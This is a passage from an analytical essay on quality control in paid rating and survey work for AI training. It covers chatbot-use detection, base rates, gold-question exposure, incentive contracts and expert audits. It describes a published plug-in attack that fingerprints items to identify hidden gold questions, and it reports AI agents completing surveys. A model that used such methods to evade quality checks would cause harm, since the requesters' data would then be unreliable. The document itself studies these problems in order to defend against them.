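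The published test of the detector is also small. The detector identified all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. That result is still consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 2.4% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), so the flags on fewer than 1% of responses could all be false alarms. The detector may also have missed agents, which is the more serious uncertainty. The 125 AI surveys came from five systems, one of them Prolific's own, and people who want to avoid detection may use other systems or set these up differently. The participants also had high approval ratings, so the results may not apply to people with weaker records.

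The earlier studies looked for people who had used a chatbot to write a long answer, while the new one looked mainly for agents that took a whole survey, so these figures don't show a fall from one third in 2023 to less than 1% in 2026. Gordon worked on both the Prolific summaries study and the 2026 preprint. Their results are compatible, because a platform could have hardly any agents and still have many people who keep a chatbot open in another window.

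Other recent work suggests that the choice of platform matters. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) tested seven platforms and found large differences among them. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and also found good data on some platforms but not others. They recommend recruiting widely for a first study and inviting only the high-quality participants to the main one, which is in effect a qualification test. If chatbots outperform people on the measures that decide who is invited back, the method needs another way to exclude chatbots.

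### What contractors say about AI training

People who train AI systems for a living describe model use as common, but their accounts do not include a rate. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media in September, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who review and improve ChatGPT's responses. He also obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects can involve more than ten thousand people.

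One contractor told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that companies often let people go for it. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three contractors worked through Mercor. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

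Under the internal instructions, reviewers may not use AI detection tools, because they "are not reliable". Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast submissions, and they judge the overall pattern. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their use of AI. This is a sensible precaution, but it also makes it hard for an innocent contractor to reply. When reviewers post examples in a chat channel and ask whether they are AI, "usually the answer is yes", according to one contractor. Those answers are reviewers' opinions of cases they already found suspicious, so they don't show how common the practice is or how often reviewers are wrong.

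In June 2026, HuffPost Greece reported on New Scientist's interviews with AI trainers. One trainer, given the pseudonym "Alice", used ChatGPT for training tasks and felt no guilt. Every company she had worked for prohibited this and tried to catch people doing it. She thought only the most careless got caught, because anyone who knows the usual signs can tell the chatbot to avoid them. She blamed the companies for expecting high-quality data while offering poor pay and insecure contracts.

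"Bob" had also used AI against the rules, but was still promoted to a job catching others who did. The report does not say why he was promoted. His employer was Outlier, according to extracts from the article reposted by a forum user, Infrapink. Monitoring software took screenshots of workers' desktops at random moments, and in them Bob found ChatGPT open in other tabs, as well as folders with revealing names. He said management's attitude to AI use ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

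"Carol" began by using a model to check her work against the project's guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income. She then found it easier to run everything through one, and she now uses one model to help create scenarios and another to help create the files that go with them. At first she still made the judgements herself and used the model as a proofreader, which might have made her more accurate. Her account shows how hard it is to divide raters into users and non-users, because a yes-or-no question about AI use would have produced the same answer at both stages.

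Working conditions probably affect how tempting it is to use a chatbot. A contractor told bianet that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that workers received no pay for tasks that ran over. In the earlier model of effort, a shorter time limit makes careful work riskier because the rater may lose the whole payment, while the effort of asking a chatbot hardly changes.

These accounts come from people whom journalists found or who chose to speak, and contractors with a grievance or an interesting story are more likely to speak. The documents Cox obtained and Mercor's statement do establish that companies prohibit model use, look for it and remove people for it. Scale AI also reportedly had trouble with model-written spam on its work for Google. None of this shows whether 2% or 40% of the work is affected.

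HuffPost Greece also reports comments by Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham on model collapse, the severe decline in ability that can follow when developers train models on other models' output. Lee thinks the worst case is unlikely in practice because even 10% human data can prevent it. His point concerns the finished model's abilities. A model trained on ratings that are 10% human could avoid collapse even if those ratings gave a poor picture of what people prefer.

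### Clicks, ratings and admission tests

Most of the measurements concern written answers, because researchers know how to examine text. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) covers open-ended survey questions, and the two 2023 studies used summaries. When a rater only clicks on the better of two responses, there is no punctuation or word choice to examine. Researchers would have to look for model use in the time the rater took, in switches between windows or in patterns across many choices.

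Indirect evidence of that kind can mislead. A group of psychologists suggested that bots had already entered one of their Prolific datasets, based on how response times varied within and between trials. Another researcher, Chetverikov, then showed that these patterns were not enough to establish that bots were present. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), the group accepts the correction but maintains that online behavioral studies are at risk.

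Raters could use models either more or less in preference work than in writing. For a short comparison, copying the prompt and two responses into a chatbot may take longer than making the choice. But if a long comparison takes ten minutes to do carefully and asking a chatbot takes one, the rater saves nine minutes, worth $2.25 at $15 an hour. Many projects also ask for a written justification of each choice, and a rater who uses a chatbot to write it may well let the chatbot make the choice too.

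In the 2025 version of their paper, Veselovsky and his co-authors predict that workers will use models for multiple-choice questions and image tasks, if they do not already. They note that newer tools can read images and answer without copying and pasting, but they did not measure how often workers use models for these tasks. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, that may provide better figures. It will measure both AI use and performance, with about 3,000 participants from Prolific and comparison groups from other platforms, but it runs until the end of December 2026.

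A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, gave the clearest account of bad preference ratings in Cox's article, and it didn't involve a language model. The contractor said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response to sabotage the training. Hidden gold items would quickly expose this if the contractor couldn't recognise them, because a random choice between two responses is right only half the time. But a rater who passed every item to a good chatbot would do well on the same gold items.

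Evidence about admission tests is even thinner. No published figure seems to exist for the share of applicants to rating work who use a model on an unsupervised qualification test, or for how much this raises their scores. The "test only" and "both" cases are plausible given what models can do and what applicants stand to gain, but nobody has measured how common they are.

### The base-rate problem

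A requester who suspects model use has to decide what to do about individual raters, and even a fairly good detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 5% of 1,000 raters use a model against the rules, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest raters. It would flag 40 raters who broke the rules and about 48 who didn't.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters cheat by handing their work to a language model, and a detector flags 40 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 950 honest raters, or about 48 people, only 46% of the roughly 88 flagged raters cheated. A requester who removes everyone flagged will lose slightly more honest raters than cheats, and ten cheats will remain.

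In general, if π is the share of raters who cheat, s the share of cheats the detector catches and f the share of honest raters it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged rater cheated is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

With the same detector, the result depends heavily on how common cheating is:

| Raters who cheat | Flagged raters who cheated |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 35% | 90% |

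How often this detector's flags are correct depends on how many raters use models, which is uncertain. If about a third do, as in the 2023 summary tasks, most flags would be correct. If the figure is nearer 1%, about six in seven would be false.

Testing people twice helps if the errors are independent. If 5% of raters cheat, 93% of those flagged twice would then be cheats, though the detector would flag only 64% of cheats both times. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. An honest rater who naturally writes like a chatbot would probably be flagged again, and the second test would make the requester more confident in the mistake.

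A false-alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic for some tools. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four language models to identify AI-written answers in surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The model with the lowest flag rate flagged 6% of the answers on average, and the one with the highest flagged 42%. If 5% of raters cheat, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 42% of honest raters, only 9% of the raters it flags are cheats.

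Such a detector can still be useful for estimating how common model use is, as long as the requester knows its error rates. The correction is

π = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

In the example with 1,000 raters, the detector flags 8.75% of them, and (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) gives the correct 5%. Zhang and her co-authors did not report this correction, but their figures allow a rough version of it. The last column assumes that each detector catches every AI-written answer and has the same false-alarm rate in the 2023 and 2024 surveys as in the earlier ones.

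| Model used as detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–24 surveys | Corrected estimate for 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |

The uncorrected figures run from 31% to 56%, and the corrected ones from 20% to 32%, close to the 2023 estimates for written summaries. The true share would be higher if the detectors missed some AI-written answers. But the rate of false alarms varied between surveys (from 1% to 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo), and so did recruitment. Two of the four earlier surveys recruited through Reddit and Craigslist, while the later ones used Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Some of the increase could come from those differences.

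A requester can estimate f, the share of human work that the detector wrongly flags, by running the detector on similar work that people did under supervision or before chatbots were available. It can estimate s, the share of model-written work that the detector flags, by having models do the task and running the detector on their answers. The detector will catch a smaller share of answers that raters have edited to avoid detection.

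## Building tests that are harder to recognise and to cheat

Detectors flag some honest raters and miss some cheats, so requesters also have reason to protect the test itself. They can write more gold items, replace old ones, keep raters from knowing what is scored, or change how they pay. These measures cost money, and honest raters bear some of the cost.

### How often raters see each gold item

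With a pool of G gold items, n raters and k gold items per rater, the average exposure of a gold item is

nk / G.

Checco and colleagues model a job with 2,000 ordinary items, in which a worker who takes the opening quiz and completes one page sees 11 gold items. After 50 such workers, each item in a pool of 100 gold items has appeared 50 × 11 / 100 = 5.5 times on average, while no ordinary item appears more than three times.

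Workers could use this difference to find the gold. In the attack that Checco and colleagues designed, each participant installs a browser plug-in that turns every item on the page into a fingerprint, a short code that barely changes if the item changes slightly, and sends it to a shared server. The server counts how often each fingerprint appears. Once the counts fall into two groups, it flags the items with the higher counts as probable gold. The server doesn't collect anyone's answers, and nobody has to tell it how much gold the job contains.

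Checco and colleagues put the chance of recognising a gold item above 99.9% after 50 workers have done one page each. That seems too high for their rule, under which the system recognises an item only once it has appeared more often than an ordinary item can. If each worker sees a random 11 of the 100 gold items, an item has about an 81% chance of appearing the required four times after 50 workers. Reaching 99.9% takes about 115 workers. The whole job needs 667 workers at one page each, so the system would still almost certainly recognise a gold item well before the job ends.

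Much of the exposure comes from the opening quiz, so it depends on how many different people do the job:

| Pages per worker | Workers needed | Average exposure with 100 gold items | Gold items needed for an average exposure of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 73 | 2,444 |
| 3 | 222 | 29 | 963 |
| 9 | 74 | 14 | 469 |

If every worker left after one page, the requester would need more gold items than ordinary ones to hide which were gold. Keeping workers longer is therefore a useful defence. Checco and colleagues suggest doing this through better task design or rewards, and expect it to improve the quality of the work too, because people get better with practice.

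Requesters could instead write more gold questions. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold from 4.4% to 12.4% of items would cost an extra 54% of what the requester had already spent on the crowd. Their estimate relies on an earlier study of search results, which put the cost of producing gold at more than four times the minimum wage.

They don't set out the steps, and the answer depends on how long an expert spends on each item. The increase adds about 96 gold items for every 1,000 ordinary ones. Suppose each ordinary item gets three answers and an expert earns four times as much as a worker. If the expert takes as long as a worker on each item, the extra cost is about 13%. If the expert takes about four times as long, which is plausible for someone who has to check the answer and write an explanation, it rises to 54%.

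To test the effect of the extra gold, Checco and colleagues replayed the records of the political-sentence job (336 workers and 29,594 judgements) as if everyone had used the plug-in. The simulated workers gave their real answers to gold items the plug-in flagged, guessed on gold it missed, and spent time only on flagged items. With 4.4% gold, they eventually finished each page in a fifth of the original time. With 12.4%, the plug-in took longer to identify the gold, but the workers' average accuracy still stayed above the 70% they needed to remain in the job. In a larger job with 4.3% gold, simulated workers saved about half their time and lost four points of accuracy.

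These simulations assume that every worker takes part. If only one in ten did, the shared records would never cover more than the equivalent of the first tenth of the job, and workers would save almost no time. In the 2015 survey of Mechanical Turk, only 13.4% of workers had a recorded connection to another worker, so word of mouth would probably not be enough, and the attack would need a popular tool. Checco and colleagues point out that many workers already use browser add-ons to manage their tasks, and that one of these could include the plug-in.

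### Retiring, rotating and generating items

Checco and colleagues also tested a cheaper defence, serving the least-seen gold items first. It changed accuracy by less than 2.5% and time by only seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is because reordering can even out the items' exposure but leaves n, k and G in the formula unchanged, so the average stays the same.

Retiring gold items lowers their exposure. If the requester withdraws each item after E showings, the job needs at least nk/E gold items in total. With a limit of three showings per item and nine pages per worker, the minimum is the 469 items in the table. A requester who cannot produce that many can choose a higher limit, but raters may then recognise items near the end of their use.

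Computerised adaptive tests in education have a similar problem. They choose each question to suit the person's earlier answers, so they tend to pick the most informative questions again and again. Test developers therefore limit the share of people who see any one question. Sympson and Hetter proposed a method in 1985 in which the program sometimes withholds a question it has selected. If it would select a question for 60% of test-takers and the limit is 20%, it shows the question on one in three of those occasions and otherwise moves on to another. A requester who favours a few very clear gold items could use the same method to spread exposure across the pool.

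Rotation takes a whole set of questions out of use for a while and brings in another. It mainly defends against shared answers, because an answer key posted this month is less useful if next month's test is different. Drawing each test at random from a large pool has a similar effect. Suppose an applicant who is 70% accurate has 30 leaked answers and needs to get nine out of ten questions right to pass. If the ten questions are always the same and the leak covers them, the applicant is certain to pass. If the test draws ten questions from a pool of 100, the chance of passing is about a third. With a pool of 300 it is 20%, not much above the 15% chance with no leaked answers.

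Different versions of a test have to be about equally hard, or passing will depend partly on which version a rater gets. To check this, test developers try out new questions before counting them towards scores, and a requester can do the same by mixing unscored questions into the work. The results also help spot leaks. If 70% of the first hundred raters answered a question correctly and 90% of the latest hundred did, the rise is unlikely to be chance. The requester should check whether scores on newly written questions have risen too, since the applicants may simply have become better.

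Software can produce some of the new items. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson et al., 2011) proposed altering items that already have trusted answers so that each new item also has a known answer. People choose the alterations by auditing earlier data. In preference work, for example, a program could take two responses that both give the correct date for an event and change the date in one of them. An expert would need to approve the method and a sample of the results, but not write every item.

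The alterations have to be substantial to defeat the plug-in. Its fingerprints are designed to match items that differ only slightly, so a hundred variants of one question could look like the same question appearing a hundred times. Checco and colleagues think the ideal defence would be to keep creating gold questions with sufficiently different fingerprints, though this would need careful and costly design. They also suggest putting the text of every item inside an image, but that would require major changes to the platform.

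Raters may recognise a pattern in the artificial errors even if the software doesn't detect one. After missing two or three altered dates, a rater could learn to check dates and neglect everything else. Artificial errors may also be easier to spot than the mistakes language models normally make, which would widen the gap between screening scores and performance on real work.

### When to announce what will be checked

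Requesters usually assume that checks work best when raters know nothing about them. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses an analogy with speeding drivers to work out when this is true of exams.

Suppose the police can patrol only part of a road. If they keep their locations secret, a driver compares the benefit of speeding with the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting a patrol. When the fine is large enough or patrols are common enough, drivers obey the limit everywhere. Otherwise they speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce their locations, because drivers would at least slow down there.

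*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), Lazear's earlier version of the argument, applies this to schoolchildren. Those who find learning hard are unlikely to learn everything, so they learn more if they know what will be on the exam. More advanced students should face a less predictable exam.

For gold items, the equivalent calculation is the earlier condition for when care pays. In that example, 10% of the items were gold, and care was worth six cents per item and cost four, so hiding which items are gold works. If longer items raise the cost of care to eight cents, a rater who considers only the money will neglect all of them.

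By Lazear's reasoning, the requester should then reveal the checks. But marking individual gold items would do little for the ordinary work. Visible patrols make the stretches of road they cover safer, and a student who learns only the exam topics still knows those topics. Careful work on gold items has no such benefit unless it teaches the rater something, because the requester already has the answers.

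Announcing the subject of the checks is more promising. Suppose the requester says that all the gold will come from one half of the work, such as the medical questions. Gold then makes up 20% of the items in that half, and care there is worth 12 cents. Raters now work carefully on half of the ordinary items instead of none. If they are 85% accurate with care and 55% without, their accuracy on ordinary items rises from 55% to 70%. Their gold score rises more, from 55% to 85%, which opens a screening gap of 15 points between the score and their ordinary work.

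The requester could concentrate the checks in time instead. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with random periods of intense surveillance. In the rating example, a requester could switch randomly between days with 20% gold and days with none. If raters knew when a crackdown was on, they would work carefully on about half the days. If they didn't, they would expect an average of 10% gold every day and neglect everything.

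Lazear's advice about beginners fits the experiments by Hettiachchi and colleagues, in which visible gold helped. New raters don't yet know the criteria, so careful work takes them longer. They could practise openly on items with known answers before moving to hidden checks. A requester can also publish its criteria, its pass mark and the number of mistakes it allows without revealing which items are gold.

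### Paying a bonus for golden questions

Liu and colleagues ask how a requester should pay a rater whose effort it cannot see. They use a principal–agent model, the standard economic description of this problem. The requester (the principal) offers a contract, and the rater (the agent) responds by choosing a level of effort, θ. The requester sees only the answers to n golden questions, the paper's name for gold items, and estimates θ as the value that makes those answers most likely. The rater receives a base payment, plus a bonus if this estimate clears a threshold.

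The rater in the model likes money, dislikes effort and risk, and will turn down a contract that is worse than the alternatives. Each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome to the rater as the last, and each additional unit of quality is worth no more to the requester than the one before. The benchmark is θ*, the effort the requester would choose if it could control the rater directly.

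The main result is that some combination of threshold, base payment and bonus leads the rater to choose θ*. A rater who makes exactly this effort may still miss the bonus by chance. The variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and Liu and colleagues prove that no contract of this kind that produces θ* can guarantee a faster rate. The requester's loss compared with the benchmark shrinks at the same rate.

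In an ordinary statistical test, the chance of failing someone who is safely above the threshold falls exponentially as the test gets longer. But a rater in that position can put in less effort without much risk to the bonus. To keep effort at θ*, the requester has to set the threshold just below θ*, and closer to it as the number of golden questions grows.

Liu and colleagues work through a case in which each answer gives a normally distributed quality score with a mean of θ and a standard deviation of 1. If the bonus is B and the rater's effort is δ above the threshold, a small increase in effort raises the expected bonus at the rate

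B × √(n / 2π) × exp(−nδ² / 2).

The rater stops adding effort when this equals the cost of adding a little more. The numbers in the table are illustrative and assume that effort costs B per unit at θ*. The last column shows what would happen if the rater's effort were fixed and the threshold stayed 0.22 below it.

| Golden questions | Threshold's distance below θ* | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance if effort were fixed |
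|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.2% | almost zero |

With 100 golden questions, a rater who does exactly what the requester wants still loses the bonus about one time in 20. Liu and colleagues also consider a contract that pays an average reward across the golden questions instead of a single bonus. Under this contract, the requester's loss shrinks faster than with the single bonus, in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of golden questions, but the requester has less control over the rater's effort.

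For preference work, Liu and colleagues choose as golden questions the pairs of responses about which a reward model is most certain. If the model gives the first response a probability p of being preferred, its certainty is 2|p − ½|, which is 0 when both responses are equally likely to be preferred and 1 when the preference is certain. Experts can then filter the selection. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, partly because a smaller set would be easier to attack.

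The model's guarantees apply only if raters cannot tell golden questions from ordinary items, because the model assumes the same θ for both. The selection method makes this harder to achieve. Liu and colleagues' experiment used two golden questions to which a reward model gave probabilities above 99.99%, and raters may recognise such one-sided pairs as checks. A rater with access to a similar reward model could also score every pair and look for extreme values. Adding some less obvious pairs with expert answers would make both tactics less reliable, but the golden questions would then be a noisier measure of effort.

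In the experiment on Prolific, all 90 raters received the same base payment and were offered a bonus worth half that amount if they answered both golden questions correctly. Because there was no group without a bonus, the experiment did not test whether the contract makes people work harder. For 45 raters, the golden questions looked like ordinary ones. For the other 45, the same questions included an instruction to choose a particular response. Everyone also answered seven other questions.

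| Type of golden question | Accuracy of raters who got both right | Accuracy of the others | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The accuracy figures are for the seven other questions. The advantage of realistic gold, about four points, is smaller than the standard error, which would be about five points even if the four groups had equal numbers of raters. The seven questions were also clearer than those in much preference work, because the researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the accepted answer a probability above 90%. The result is weak evidence for the advice to make gold look ordinary.

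### What tests cost honest raters

All of these defences count a mismatch with the answer key on a gold item against the rater, but the key is sometimes wrong. In the earlier ten-item test, a rater who is 90% accurate has a 74% chance of passing. If each question has two possible answers, one error in the key lowers that chance to 43%. An ambiguous question has a similar effect on raters who choose a reasonable answer that the requester did not expect.

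Bad luck can also remove honest raters after admission. After nine pages, a rater whose true accuracy on Figure Eight's gold items is 75% would be below the default 70% threshold about a third of the time.

A low score also doesn't show whether the rater was dishonest. When items have two possible answers, a careful rater who is 70% accurate has the same expected score as a rater who could be 90% accurate but guesses on half the items. The first needs training or easier work, and the second needs a reason to try harder. El Maarry and Balke have raised this objection to gold questions, which can remove honest but less skilled workers as if they were cheats. Mixing easy and hard gold items would help separate the two, because a careful rater should get most of the easy ones right, while a rater who guesses will miss some of those too.

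In *Quest for the Gold Par* (2018), El Maarry and Balke propose adjusting the number of gold questions to each worker, assuming that good workers need fewer. This would save money and reduce the chance of removing a good worker by accident. But good workers who learn that they face fewer checks would have less financial reason to be careful.

Extra monitoring can create new mistakes. Checco and colleagues consider flagging workers who answer unusually fast or spend much less time on ordinary items than on gold. They warn that this would flag some people who are simply quick, or who take extra care when they recognise a check but still do the rest properly. Determined cheats could avoid being flagged by working on several tasks at once. They also cite research that links electronic surveillance at work to lower trust in management.

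Requesters still have a strong case for testing. They recruit large numbers of strangers over the internet, and even Checco and colleagues, who call the relationship between workers and requesters fundamentally exploitative, accept that building trust with such a workforce would be very hard. In the earlier example, raters would get 20% of ordinary items wrong if every applicant were admitted, but 13.4% with the ten-item test. Testing also benefits careful raters, because careless colleagues can outvote them when the requester uses the majority answer. Explaining every rejection in full would also give cheats useful information.

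Requesters can use these tests and still pay applicants for their time. Suppose a test takes 50 minutes, like the first one for *Llama 2*, and one applicant in five passes. If the test is unpaid, the four who fail each lose time worth $12.50 at $15 an hour. Paying all five would cost the requester $62.50 for each rater it admits. That equals about 4% of the rater's wages if they go on to work 100 hours, but 42% if they leave after ten. Some people would also apply only for the fee. A requester could limit both the expense and such applications by starting with a check of a few minutes and paying those who pass it to take the long test.

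Paying raters to take the test probably wouldn't reduce cheating much, because access to the work is worth far more than the fee. The main advantage of paying them is that it makes it fairer to ask for a longer test, which better separates strong raters from weak ones.

Correcting wrong gold answers is cheaper than replacing good raters. If 20 raters who are each 85% accurate answer an item, about three should disagree with the answer key when the key is right, and about 17 when it is wrong. An expert should review any item where most good raters disagree with the key. The raters may share a misunderstanding, in which case the instructions probably need work. If the key is wrong, the requester can rescore everyone who saw the item and reinstate any raters it wrongly removed.

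Appeals uncover these errors sooner, especially on items that only a few people have answered. They also reveal which items are gold, so a requester that explains its decision should then retire the item. Waiting to explain until the whole set is retired would protect the gold better, but a rater who has lost their income may be unable to wait that long. An expert could instead review the disputed answer immediately, restore the rater's access if the key was wrong, and publish the explanation later.

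## Auditing ordinary work after it is submitted

An audit measures raters' ordinary work directly, whereas even a gold set that nobody can recognise or share only shows how they do on gold items. After raters submit their answers, the requester picks some of the items at random and has experts answer the same questions. The share of the raters' answers that match the experts' is an estimate of W, the accuracy of the work that raters deliver.

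### What an audit can catch

Raters can't tell which items will be audited, because the requester chooses them only after the work is submitted. There is no answer key to leak, and a tool that counts how often each item appears can't identify them. In the earlier condition for when careful work is worthwhile, q × d × L > c, the chance of a check (q) is the same for every item, so a rater can't save effort by being careful only on the items that will be audited.

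A rater can still be careless everywhere. With the earlier figures, a rater gains financially from being careful only if the requester checks more than one item in 15. If it checks fewer, a rater who cares only about money has no reason to be careful, but the requester will at least see the resulting low accuracy. The requester also has to audit at unpredictable times. If it always audits the first week's work, raters can be careless after that.

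An audit doesn't show who did the work. If a language model is more accurate than the rater who uses it, a requester that pays bonuses for audited accuracy rewards raters for using the model.

### Running the audit

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes how to audit work that a project hands out in batches. Experts inspect a random sample of each batch. If the sample contains too many errors, the project can correct the guidelines, retrain the annotators or redo the batch before continuing.

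In their version, the expert sees each annotation and marks it correct or incorrect. For preference work, it is safer to hide the rater's answer, because an unsure expert may go along with it. If seeing the answer changed the expert's mind in a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, measured accuracy would rise from 80% to 84%.

The sampled items should also be as independent as possible. A labeller on OpenAI's InstructGPT project who ranked nine responses to one prompt produced 36 pairs, and misreading that prompt could spoil many of them. Fifty pairs from 50 prompts are therefore much more informative than 50 pairs from five prompts. Klie and colleagues similarly recommend sampling word labels by the sentence.

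Experts make mistakes too, and these usually make the rater look worse. Suppose there are two possible answers, the rater is right with probability w, the expert is right with probability e, and their errors are independent. Their answers match with probability

m = we + (1 − w)(1 − e).

A rater who is 86% accurate matches a 95% accurate expert 82.4% of the time, but matches an 85% accurate expert only 75.2% of the time. The weaker expert would make the rater's screening gap look almost 11 points wider than it is. If the requester knows e, it can correct for this with

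w = (m − (1 − e)) / (2e − 1).

It can estimate e by having two experts judge some of the same items separately and converting their agreement into accuracy with the formula used earlier for the summary comparisons.

### How many items to audit

If the audit finds an accuracy of W on n items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(W(1 − W) / n).

The table shows the margins of error when true accuracy is 86%. In 95 out of 100 such audits, the estimate will be within roughly the listed margin of the true accuracy.

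| Audited items | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 4.8 |
| 400 | 3.4 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The formula is good enough for planning, but Klie and colleagues warn against using it to report results when the error rate is close to zero. They recommend exact intervals, which needn't be symmetrical. If a rater gets 43 out of 50 audited items right, for example, the exact interval runs from about 73% to 94%. Klie and colleagues also find that projects often choose sample sizes without statistical justification, and often make them too small.

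If a requester only needs to know whether the work is good enough, it can inspect fewer items by using acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The requester sets an error rate it would be happy with, a higher one it would not tolerate, and the risks it will take of rejecting good work and accepting bad work. It can then inspect one sample of fixed size, or inspect items one at a time and stop as soon as the result is clear.

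Klie and colleagues simulated this on two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. They set the acceptable error rate at 2% and the intolerable rate at 5%, with a 5% risk of rejecting good work and a 20% risk of accepting bad work. The last column shows the average when items were inspected one at a time, up to a maximum.

| Dataset | Actual errors | Items needed to estimate the error rate | Items in one fixed sample | Items when stopping early |
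|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text | 6.4% | 288–443 | 278 | 98 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2.0% | 260–501 | 305 | 155 |

Klie and colleagues put the general saving at up to 50%. The saving was larger for the first dataset because its error rate was so far above the limit that inspectors could stop early. It shrinks when the error rate falls between the two limits, because inspectors then need more evidence to decide either way.

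The same method works for one rater. Suppose the requester wants to keep raters who are 86% accurate and remove those who are 72% accurate, with a 5% risk of error either way. The requester keeps a running total that starts at zero, adding 0.69 whenever the rater's answer differs from the expert's and subtracting 0.18 whenever they match. The two changes are the natural logarithms of 28/14 and 72/86, which compare how likely each result is for the two kinds of rater. The rater stays if the total falls to −2.94 and leaves if it rises to 2.94. An audit could end after 17 matches or five mismatches in a row. For raters at either of these accuracy levels, the audit would take between 40 and 50 items on average, compared with close to 100 for a fixed sample.

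### One rater's gap

An audit provides an estimate of a rater's screening gap. Suppose a rater got 38 of 40 gold items right (95%) and 43 of 50 audited items right (86%). The estimated gap is nine points, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. The gold score is already known, so the uncertainty about how much it overstates the work comes only from the audit.

If the requester wants to know whether this rater is consistently better on gold, it also has to allow for luck in the gold score. The standard error of the difference is

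√(0.95 × 0.05 / 40 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 50) = 0.060,

or six points, which gives a margin of 11.8 points. The rater's long-run gap could be anywhere from about −3 to 21 points. More gold items would hardly help, because the audit alone accounts for 9.6 points of the margin.

A requester with 40 such raters could audit five items from each. Those 200 items would be enough to estimate the team's average accuracy to within about 4.8 points. Estimating each rater's accuracy that precisely would take 200 items per rater, or 8,000 in total. Suppose each rater labels 1,000 items a week at two minutes per item and $15 an hour, and the experts who audit them work at the same speed for $60 an hour. The labels would cost $20,000 a week. The team audit would cost $400, and the individual audits would cost $16,000.

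The team's results also improve the estimates for individuals. Suppose the 40 raters' estimated gaps average nine points, with a standard deviation of 7.8. Sampling error of six points explains more than half of the variance, since 7.8² is about 61 and 6² is 36. The remaining variance of 25 means that the true gaps have a standard deviation of about five points. A rater's own result should therefore receive a weight of 25/61, or 41%, and the team average should receive the rest. For someone with an estimated gap of 20 points, the better estimate is

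9 + 0.41 × (20 − 9) = 13.5 points.

Without this adjustment, the requester would treat bad luck in the audit as evidence against the rater. Even a gap that is reliably above zero doesn't show misconduct, because gold items may be easier for everyone. A gap much wider than the team's is more suspicious.

The Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the screening gap. Raters who got both realistic golden questions right scored 100% on gold by definition, and 92.2% on the other questions. If passing had required getting both right, the gap would have been 7.8 points. With golden questions that contained an instruction, it would have been 9.7 points. Lucky passes probably explain some of the gap, because the test would have had only two questions. But the gap could well have been wider on a random sample of ordinary preference work, which has more close calls.

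### Close calls

*How Humans Help LLMs* argues that expert audits are a poor way to assess people who label preferences. It calculates the lowest error rate that any test of a rater's commitment could achieve on four public datasets. Three of them had many close choices, and a test needed 100 to 500 audited items per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth had mostly clear choices and needed far fewer. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, a company that can afford to audit several hundred of them could pay the experts to do the labelling instead, though it would then need a way to assess the experts.

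The reason is that careful and careless raters give similar answers to close calls. Suppose a share p of people prefer the first response, and the expert prefers it with probability pₑ. If the rater gives full attention to a share θ of the items and guesses on the rest, they match the expert with probability

½ + 2θ(p − ½)(pₑ − ½).

The table compares a rater who is always careful with one who guesses on a fifth of the items. It assumes the expert's preferences are split the same way as everyone else's. The last column shows how many audited items it takes to tell the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error either way.

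| How people's preferences split | Matches if always careful | Matches if careful 80% of the time | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 5% | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| 65% to 35% | 54.5% | 53.6% | about 33,000 |

This is a strong argument against using audits alone to find careless individuals, but a weaker one against using them to measure the data, because 200 audited items can still show how often the team's choices match the experts'. The requester also needs clear gold items to catch guesswork.

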